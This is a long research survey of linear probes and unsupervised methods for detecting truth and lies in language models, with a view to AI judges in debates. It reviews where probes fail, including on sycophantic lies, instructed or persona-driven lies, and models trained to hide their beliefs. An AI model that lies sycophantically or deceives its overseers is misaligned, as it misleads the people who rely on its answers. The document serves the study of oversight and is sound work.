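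The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues compare their probe with guessing and with asking the model, while Azizian and colleagues compare theirs with a probe trained for the task. Liu's probes also fall short of that stricter standard. Logistic regression reached 79.1% when the training data included the test datasets, ten points more than without them. Liu and colleagues also used far more datasets and mostly scored supplied answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues scored the model's own answers. A probe can partly succeed on a model's own answers by detecting how hard the question is for the model. Detecting difficulty doesn't help a probe choose between two rival answers to the same question, so Liu's setup is closer to a dispute.

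Even when a probe ranks claims fairly well on a new task, a cut-off score chosen on old tasks may not carry over. Azizian and colleagues wanted to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen dataset. With the default cut-off, their probes approved 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious statistical method brought the average down to 9%, but the probes then approved only 24% of correct answers, so a judge who used that method would get no help with most true claims.

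Probes can also transfer well. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues fitted probes to simple factual statements and applied them to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes generally ranked answers better than probes fitted to MMLU itself. The researchers then sampled the model's answers to trivia questions and kept those that a probe scored above 0.5. This kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%.

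Probes can also transfer poorly to claims that take more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder. One statement lists Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund and claims that exactly two of them are in Germany. The model could locate individual cities, so it had the necessary facts. Yet a probe fitted to a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to five-city statements. Probes fitted to sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, which may be part of the problem. Either way, a judge would do better to split a compound claim into single facts and probe each one.

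### Wording and preceding text

A probe can score a claim differently when the surrounding text changes, even if the claim resembles the probe's training data. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted to bare statements with probes fitted to the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probe directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. When they applied the bare-statement probes to prompts with the question, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the presence of a question mattered more than its wording.

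Including the question in the prompts also made some probes more useful. A probe fitted to two-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on simple facts with the question, but transferred only weakly without it. Asking the model to evaluate the claim may therefore help even if the judge plans to ignore its answer. The judge must use the same question when fitting the probe and when scoring the disputed claim.

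In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found that putting a premise before a claim could shift a probe's assessment of the claim. If the text before "Sydney is the capital of Australia" states that the government moved there last year, a higher score may be a reasonable assessment of what follows from the text. But a judge wants to know whether the claim is true, and the premises in a debate come from people or systems defending a side.

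Not all false text has this effect. Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU question and found that the probes performed almost identically whether all five answers were correct or three were wrong. But the wrong answers concerned other questions, so unlike an opponent's false premise about Sydney, they gave the model no reason to change its assessment of the claim the probe was scoring.

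Probes can also err when a model is given instructions or a role. Bürger and colleagues applied probes fitted to plain statements to role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent is asked about termites. Their own method, which combines $t_G$ with a direction for polarity, correctly classified 94% of clear lies and clear truthful replies. The difference of means classified 90% correctly and logistic regression only 79%, although logistic regression had been as good as any method on plain statements. These results are encouraging, but a probe could have scored well partly by detecting differences between the prompts, because the lying agent's prompt mentioned hidden termites and a sales target and the honest agent's did not.

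*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* removes that shortcut. The researchers asked three models roughly 100 questions for each of 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected the persona's false answers and the ordinary assistant's true ones. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In a stricter test, both answers followed the persona prompt, so the prompt gave no clue to which answer was true.

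They also built a test in which the model's supplied answer is either true or obedient to the prompt, but not both. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the supplied answer is either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for four of the ten probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced the "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the model as it answers that follow-up question.

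| Training data | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe does well in the first column, but it tended to rank false answers above true ones when both followed the persona prompt. The probe fitted to simple facts was stable in that case, but it strongly tended to rank false answers that followed the prompt above true answers that disobeyed it. This would be a serious flaw in a debate with assigned sides, where a debater defending a falsehood may be obeying its instructions.

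The last row shows that the remedy from the access-flag game also works here. The researchers instructed the model to answer yes/no questions wrongly, then supplied both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The 0.98 on personas is more informative because the training data contained no personas, although personas also set obedience against truth. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

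### A spectrum of truth directions

Some of these results suggest a single truth direction and others suggest many. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that the same model contains some directions that separate true from false on nearly every kind of claim, some that work on only one kind, and others in between. A probe fitted to one dataset usually finds a mixture of these, so it may fail on other datasets even though the model contains a more general direction.

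They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (inferences such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (judgements about whether an action is wrong)

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. The fictional result slightly complicates using the probes to judge claims, because Frodo never existed. A probe that gives the sentence about him a high score is tracking truth within an accepted story rather than truth about the world.

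The same probes failed on two other datasets, one of which contained sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert favouring one answer. They paired cases where the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's with cases where the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement. A judge model that gives in to a confident debater would be doing much the same thing as the model that abandoned its answer.

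The other dataset reversed what the user expected. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. Ying and colleagues count the true statement as the lie because it violates what the user asked for. With these labels, a probe that perfectly followed literal truth would score 0, and one that perfectly followed their notion of honesty would score 1. A score near 0.55 means the probes followed neither literal truth nor this notion of honesty.

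A probe fitted to all the datasets together performed well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that single datasets fail to reveal it. But the joint probe has to treat a true statement as honest in an ordinary prompt and as a lie in the "dishonest person" prompt. A judge needs the opposite when a debater has been told to defend a falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labelled instructed falsehoods as false and also got nearly perfect results on the same Llama model. As with the quirky models, the labels determine whether the probe's verdict on a statement reverses when the prompt calls for lying.

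### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

Ying and colleagues also explain why ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. It gives equal weight to every direction in the space of hidden states, but the hidden states vary along only a small fraction of them. Two probes may differ greatly along directions where the hidden states barely vary, and this has almost no effect on their scores. To correct for this, the researchers weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the hidden states vary:

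$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, the weighted similarity is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9)$, or about 0.83. The probes give the second number opposite weights, but it varies so little that they give most claims similar scores.

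The formula is the correlation, on the test claims, between the scores of a probe fitted to one dataset and those of a probe fitted to the test dataset. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary version. This strong fit makes sense because if the test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores closely follow it will also rank the claims well.

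Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosine similarities near zero both for a pair of probes with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 and for a pair with 0.60. Nearly perpendicular directions, like those Azizian and colleagues found, therefore don't prove that two tasks lack a common representation of truth. This weakens one argument for separate truth directions, but it doesn't change the measured drops in accuracy on new tasks.

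A judge can't use the weighted measure to find out whether a probe will work on a disputed claim, because the measure requires a probe fitted to labelled examples of the same kind as the test claims. A judge who had those examples could just use that probe. Without labels, a judge can score a batch of disputed claims with two different probes and correlate the results. A low correlation shows that at least one probe is unreliable on those claims, but a high correlation is only weak evidence that both are reliable, because they may respond to the same misleading cue.

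### Base models and chat models

Chat models start as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and are then trained further to follow instructions and please users. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages in the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using probes fitted to the other types of truth. On sycophantic lies, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in both base models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. The researchers infer that the later training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods in the space of hidden states, and suggest that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

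The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, because it compares models before and after training without changing the representation to see whether sycophancy changes. The result also depends on how one fits the probe, since in two Qwen models the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights. And 0.74 is still weak, so switching to a base model would not solve the judge's problem.

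### Why a judge may not find a direction that exists

Ying and colleagues then separated general directions from dataset-specific ones. They fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction from every hidden state, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked well on one dataset and near chance on the rest. Pushing the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Llama along the specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. So the most general direction may help detect falsehoods but play little part in producing correct answers.

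A judge with labels from only one kind of claim can't reliably identify the general direction. Most of the truth types had about 1,200 examples, and each hidden state in the 70-billion-parameter model contains 8,192 numbers. With more numbers than examples, infinitely many directions will normally fit the training labels perfectly. Some of these directions also work on sycophantic lies and some don't, but the judge can't tell them apart using the training claims. The fitting procedure selects one by a criterion unrelated to sycophancy, such as keeping the weights small.

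The joint probe succeeded because it was trained on labelled examples of sycophancy, which ruled out the directions that fail on it. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable direction exists, but not that someone without those labels could have found it. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, and warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection. For a dispute, this means training on settled questions that include negations, compound claims, misleading premises and instructions to defend the wrong side. A judge can prepare for these known problems, but a model may also state falsehoods for a reason that nobody thought to cover in the training data.

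Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, whose prompts told or encouraged them to lie. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then tested them on 13 models that had been trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities performed much worse on these models, although the "Did you lie?" probe kept the most signal. Only a detector that read the model's written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That result was partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had used the same written reasoning to verify what the models believed.

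## Tests in which truth is not the strongest feature

A supervised probe learns from claims labelled true or false, which ties it to truth at least on those claims. CCS uses no labels. Its loss only requires confident and opposite scores for the two completions of a question, and many properties besides truth can meet that requirement. A method without labels tends to find the property that most strongly separates the model's hidden states. For a contested public claim, that may be which political side the claim favours.

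### Why the CCS loss doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. Take a property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let the probe score the two completions as

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The scores add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The final score is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which equals $h$. The probe therefore sorts the questions by $h$, whatever $h$ is.

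Four claims are enough to show the problem. Suppose that most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia but know the capital of France. The table gives $p^+$ and $p^-$ for three probes: one follows truth, one follows popular belief, and one follows whether the claim is about Australia.

| Claim | Truth | Popular belief | About Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
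| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Paris is the capital of France | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

All twelve pairs of scores have a loss of zero. Real probes can't output exactly 0 or 1, but with scores of 0.01 and 0.99 every pair would have a loss of 0.0001, so the three probes would still tie. A judge could test them on the French claims, which nobody disputes. The third probe would fail because it gives Paris and Lyon the same score. The second would pass, but its scores would then support the claim about Sydney.

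A second proof shows that, under a corrected loss, any probe can be altered to give any chosen pattern of verdicts without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the chosen one, the altered probe replaces both scores with one minus the score. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3, which favour "yes", become 0.2 and 0.7, which favour "no". Under the original loss, the first pair has a loss of 0.10 and the second 0.05, because the confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry and corrected it, so that both pairs have a loss of 0.05.

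The proofs don't show that a search will find these probes, or even that a linear probe can produce their scores. Popular belief is a plausible candidate because it changes between the two completions, as truth does: "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" agrees with popular belief, and the same question with "No" contradicts it. But both completions are about Australia, so the third probe would need a direction that responds to the combination of the country and the last word. Experiments would have to show whether models represent such combinations.

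### Irrelevant words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free methods on film reviews, mainly using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had two completions, one calling the review positive and the other negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both completions of a pair. The methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The principal component separated Banana from Shed instead, as did k-means, a method that divides the data into two clusters. Of 50 CCS runs that differed only in their random starting points, a substantial number separated the two words perfectly. Logistic regression trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the hidden states still contained that information.

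Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the researchers also ran a more natural test. They introduced Alice as an expert everyone agrees with, and inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The label-free methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla and in T5, an older model with 11 billion parameters. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the researchers repeated the opinion several times. Debaters also repeat their positions, so this resistance may not protect a judge model for long.

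The result doesn't show that the models represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" after "Alice thinks" matches the one at the end of the prompt, since that also changes between the completions. The problem for a judge is the same either way, because the probe tracks a character's assertion instead of the answer.

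In a subtler test, the task was to choose a text's topic. According to the worked examples, Alice disliked capitalism and avoided the answer "company" even when it was right, but she gave no opinion on the new texts. When those texts were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. The principal component and k-means methods stayed accurate.

The wording of the prompt also mattered without an inserted distraction. On TruthfulQA, the label-free methods were more accurate in Chinchilla when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation and warned against common myths, although the effect was less regular in other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected the model's knowledge would not depend on such an instruction. That seems too strong, since the instruction may change what the model computes when processing the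 claim. But a judge who gets different scores from two reasonable prompts has no principled way to choose between them.

Burns suggested that few properties would behave like truth, so one could list the candidates and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They also expect more elaborate consistency requirements to fail, because another person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In the table above, for example, each country has exactly one capital according to popular belief.

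### Normalising within clusters

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word is in both completions and might be expected to cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by an interaction between the word and the completion's ending. Suppose that ending in "positive" rather than "negative" raises some number in the hidden state by 6 after a Banana prompt but by 4 after a Shed prompt. The standard normalisation subtracts the average effect of 5, leaving a difference of +1 for Banana pairs and −1 for Shed pairs, which is the kind of pattern that CCS rewards.

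Their remedy is to normalise the two groups separately, without knowing in advance what the groups are. They average the two hidden states in each pair, which cancels anything that flips between the completions, including truth, but keeps the extra word, which does not flip. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, ideally with Banana pairs in one cluster and Shed pairs in the other. Normalising within each cluster subtracts 6 from the first and 4 from the second, which leaves only truth for CCS to find. Each cluster still needs a mixture of questions with different correct answers, or the subtraction would remove truth as well.

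The table gives accuracy on the film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Standard normalisation | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Supervised logistic regression scored 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion, so the repair closed more than half of the gap in three of the four cases. It usually helped in five other models too, but it made results worse in Phi-2 when the prompt included Alice's opinion. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had found. In Mistral-7B, most CCS probes scored near chance when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion.

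The repair can't remove a property that, like truth, flips between the two versions of a claim. Popular belief is such a property, and it cancels in the average, so the clustering algorithm cannot detect it. Laurito and colleagues therefore don't claim to separate a model's own knowledge from a simulated person's. Their method also did not reduce sensitivity to wording. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, the principal component under either normalisation scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor.

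### Political statements and a professor's opinion

Film reviews and random words are very different from public controversies. The closest test to a public controversy is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which compared probes with stated answers. Most of its experiments used the base model Llama 3.1 8B and required a verdict without written reasoning.

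| Method | What it reads | Labels used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Output probabilities | None |
| Few-shot prompting with random labels | Output probabilities | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Output probabilities | The model's own, revised over several rounds |
| Random probe | Hidden states | None |
| CCS; principal component | Hidden states | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Hidden states | Number comparisons |
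| CCS plus easy labels | Hidden states | Number comparisons |
| Ensembles of probes | Hidden states | None, or number comparisons |

Each number comparison is a statement that one number is larger than another, which anyone can check. A supervised probe and prompting with correctly labelled examples served as upper bounds. As in earlier work, the researchers used test labels to choose the sign of the label-free probes.

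The ensembles are built in the hope that truth is one of the salient properties, even if it isn't the strongest. Each combines 128 or 256 members, which are either random probes or principal components. One version gives a member a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble built so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The other gives more weight to members that do well on the number comparisons.

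For the political test, Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a collection of statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method that sorts the statements by politics does no better than guessing at which are factually correct. The researchers specified which property they wanted only in the prompt, where they claimed either that the statement was left-wing or that it was factually correct.

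The methods matched the political labels when the prompt was about politics, as they should, but they also agreed more with those labels than with the factual ones when the prompt was about factual correctness. This was true of the probes and of zero-shot and few-shot prompting, but not of the ensembles of principal components. If a judge asks whether crime rose under a particular governor, a high score may therefore reflect which party the claim helps. Agreement between a probe and a stated answer would be weak evidence for the claim, because both may reflect the same political cue.

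The failure may be partly due to missing information, since a model with 8 billion parameters may have little information about a politician's particular statistic, while the political slant is often apparent from the words alone. The ensembles' success suggests that the hidden states did contain some factual information, though perhaps not much. A base model may also be a poor guide to the answers of a chat model, which is trained to respond to the question in the prompt. The greater resistance of the instruction-tuned T5 supports this, but Canavan and colleagues did not test a chat model on these statements.

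A judge can't simply adopt the ensembles of principal components either. On a set of online comments, the researchers asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, though toxicity was the more salient property. The ensembles failed, as did every other label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which had failed on the political statements. Without labels, a judge can't know in advance which method will work.

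Mathematics gives a cleaner test because the model clearly has some ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Each problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most accuracies changed by less than 5 points, and when they changed the tense of its verbs, most changed by less than 2.

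Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does more damage because it is more salient, but they infer its salience from the damage instead of measuring it separately. Another possible reason is that a professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, is normally good evidence, so a model that is uncertain about the arithmetic may reasonably give it some weight. The opinion was useless here only because the researchers had made the professor right half the time. Similarly, when debaters are assigned sides, their confidence is not evidence of which side is correct.

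Normalising within clusters did little to help CCS or the principal component against the professor's opinion, although it had helped CCS against Alice's. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

The researchers also varied the share of correct solutions in the data used to fit the probes. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and the principal component did much worse than with a balanced set. This is expected, because the normalisation subtracts whatever all the pairs have in common. When all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data, although they should have failed for the same reason. Nobody has explained this asymmetry, so a judge who doesn't know how many disputed claims are true can't predict how much an imbalance will matter.

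### Confidence on claims with no settled answer

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and a mix of GSM8K solutions and political statements to test how the methods score normative claims. They had another model rewrite the political statements to contain only claims nobody could mark right or wrong, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. An ideal method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low and political statements in between.

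They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}V_M}{\tfrac{1}{2}V_M + \tfrac{1}{2}V_P + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2}$$

Here $V_M$ and $V_P$ are the variances of the mathematics and political scores, and $\mu_M$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The result is 1 if every political statement gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

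Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well (AUROC above 0.8), but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores are 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. From the scores alone, a judge could hardly tell whether a claim was checkable or a matter of values.

A low value can also occur when a method separates topics instead of truth from falsehood. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics, which increases the last term in the denominator. This is a failure to find truth, but it differs from treating political opinions as facts, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial mixture encouraged this separation. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting gives clearer evidence of overconfidence, because it ranked the mathematics solutions well and was still confident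 about politics. It ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the team's blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026).

The CCS loss penalises scores near 0.5, which are the right scores for such claims. The prompting methods had a similar limitation, because they compared only the probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. A judge who asks the model directly can also offer "no verdict" or "this is a matter of opinion" as an answer, although this experiment doesn't show how well a model would use that option without examples.

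The problem was manageable with labels. The researchers fitted a supervised probe with a target of 0.5 for normative claims, and its scores came out roughly as intended. Such labels are easy to get, since a person can usually recognise a normative claim by reading it. A judge could also set these claims aside before consulting a probe. Factual claims that the model has no information about are harder, because a reader can't identify them from their wording. The mixture of mathematics and politics did not include any claims of this kind.

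### Labels that predict one another

Another way to do without labels uses only the model's output probabilities, so it yields a form of stated answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which labels a whole batch of claims at once. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score of a set of labels is

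$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ its label, $I$ the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ a constant that sets the balance between the two terms.

To compute the first term, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the probability of the hidden label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If each label in a set of four has a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum is about −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.77, which is worse. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method includes a second term. On factual questions, this term counts cases where two different answers to the same question are both labelled true.

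There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It gives each claim the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start, but does so less often as it proceeds. The model can then be trained on the finished labels as if people had supplied them.

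This worked remarkably well on standard tests. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from three sources.

| Test | Coherence maximisation | GPT-4o's labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |

Zero-shot answers were often no better than guessing on the same tests, and CCS was far less accurate than coherence maximisation. Coherence maximisation also did well at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that people find hard. It was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 60% for people and 80.5% for training on correct labels.

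In earlier comparisons, supervised probes far outperformed P(True) on misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result suggests that much of that gap came from how researchers had obtained the stated answers. But the 90.9% comes from a model with 70 billion parameters, and in the 8-billion-parameter version the method fell moderately short of the results obtained with correct labels. The method also used 2,560 unlabelled examples of the same kind, whereas a judge may have only one disputed claim. And TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so its answers may have been in the models' training data. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama, although they give reasons to think the problem is minor.

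They also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked which poem was better but didn't mention the sun. Coherence maximisation did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. So the method can only recover a concept that is already salient to the model.

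Mutual predictability only partly answers Farquhar and colleagues' objection, though Wen and colleagues present it as an answer. In the example of the four capitals, the rule against two true answers to one question excludes the labels for "about Australia", which mark both Canberra and Sydney as true, but not the labels for popular belief, which mark Sydney and Paris as true. The popular-belief labels may also be easy to predict from one another if the model represents what most people think. The choice between truth and popular belief then depends again on salience, that is, on which is more natural to the model.

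The same could happen with political leaning. Canavan and colleagues did not run coherence maximisation on the PolitiFact statements, but they used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a related method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. Its labels followed political leaning even though the prompt named the property the researchers wanted, which the prompt in the poem task did not.

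### Comparing probes and stated answers under distraction

Prompting also failed on the political statements, so it would be unfair to count these failures against probes alone. Laurito and colleagues measured zero-shot answers when the prompt included Alice's opinion of a film review. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.59, close to the standard CCS probe's 0.56. Accuracy barely changed in four of the other five models, two of which were already near chance, and rose in Phi-2. Normalising within clusters raised the accuracy of Mistral's CCS probe to 0.77, so a label-free probe can beat the zero-shot answer here if this correction works.

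Probes appear to have a much bigger advantage in the test where Alice dislikes capitalism. When Laurito and colleagues repeated it, Mistral-7B's zero-shot accuracy on texts about companies fell from 0.96 to 0.39, and Llama-3-8B's from 0.97 to 0.17. The principal component classified all of Mistral's company texts correctly, and most CCS probes were accurate too, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues had found in the larger Chinchilla. But the prompt ended with "Alice says", so a model that gave the wrong topic was correctly predicting her answer. As with the quirky models, the prompt called for a false answer. The probe can therefore recover the correct topic despite the role, but a direct question about the topic might have done so too.

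Whether a method used labels made a more consistent difference than whether it used hidden states or output. Logistic regression, which is trained on labels, worked in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments and was the most accurate probing method in both of Laurito and colleagues' tests on film reviews. Someone who expects political leaning to interfere can fit a probe to settled claims that include as many true statements from the left as from the right, and as many false ones, so that leaning doesn't help predict the labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that without labels, failures may go unnoticed because there is nothing to check the scores against.

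A judge can run some checks without knowing which disputed claims are true. One is to add a random opinion to each prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and see whether the scores change with it. People can also usually agree more easily on which party a claim helps than on whether it is correct, so a judge can score a batch of political claims and compare the scores with the claims' political leanings. If nearly all the claims from one side get high scores and nearly all those from the other get low ones, the method is probably sorting by politics.

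## Experiments with AI judges and debaters

In a debate between AI systems, researchers could probe the judge, the debaters, or a third model outside the debate. A probe on the judge can estimate which answer is better, or how far to trust the judge's verdict. A probe on a debater can estimate whether the debater's hidden states represent its claim as true. A probe on the third model adds an assessment of the claim from a system that isn't defending either side. Researchers have mostly studied judges, usually ones that compare two finished answers instead of reading a debate.

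### Correcting a judge's verdict

Developers use language models as judges to rank other models and to produce training data. Such a judge is given a question with two answers and chooses one, but its verdict can depend on which answer comes first or which is longer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested whether a probe on the judge could correct these mistakes. They ran 50 open models as judges on eight collections of answer pairs labeled with the better answer. They recorded hidden states as each judge gave its verdict, fitted logistic probes to predict the labels from these states, and tested the probes on other pairs.

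The table gives accuracy for five of the collections and the average for all eight. The small probe uses the result of applying the model's own output step to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. The large probe uses the hidden states directly. The "length only" column shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Collection | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders averaged | Small probe | Large probe |
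|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Average of all eight | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

The small probe beat the verdict on all eight collections, by 0.12 on average. Some of this gain is possible without a probe, because a judge that sees each pair in both orders and averages the results cancels out a general preference for one position. The probe beat that judge by only 0.07. Most of that lead came from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, and on the other six collections it averaged about 0.015.

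The designers of LLMBar chose pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more polished. The judges therefore score below 50% on these pairs, while always choosing the shorter answer would be right 80% of the time. Because a probe could have learned that rule from the labels, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before fitting. The large probe's accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe fitted to shuffled labels. So the hidden states contained some information about answer quality, but roughly half of the probe's advantage over guessing depended on surface features.

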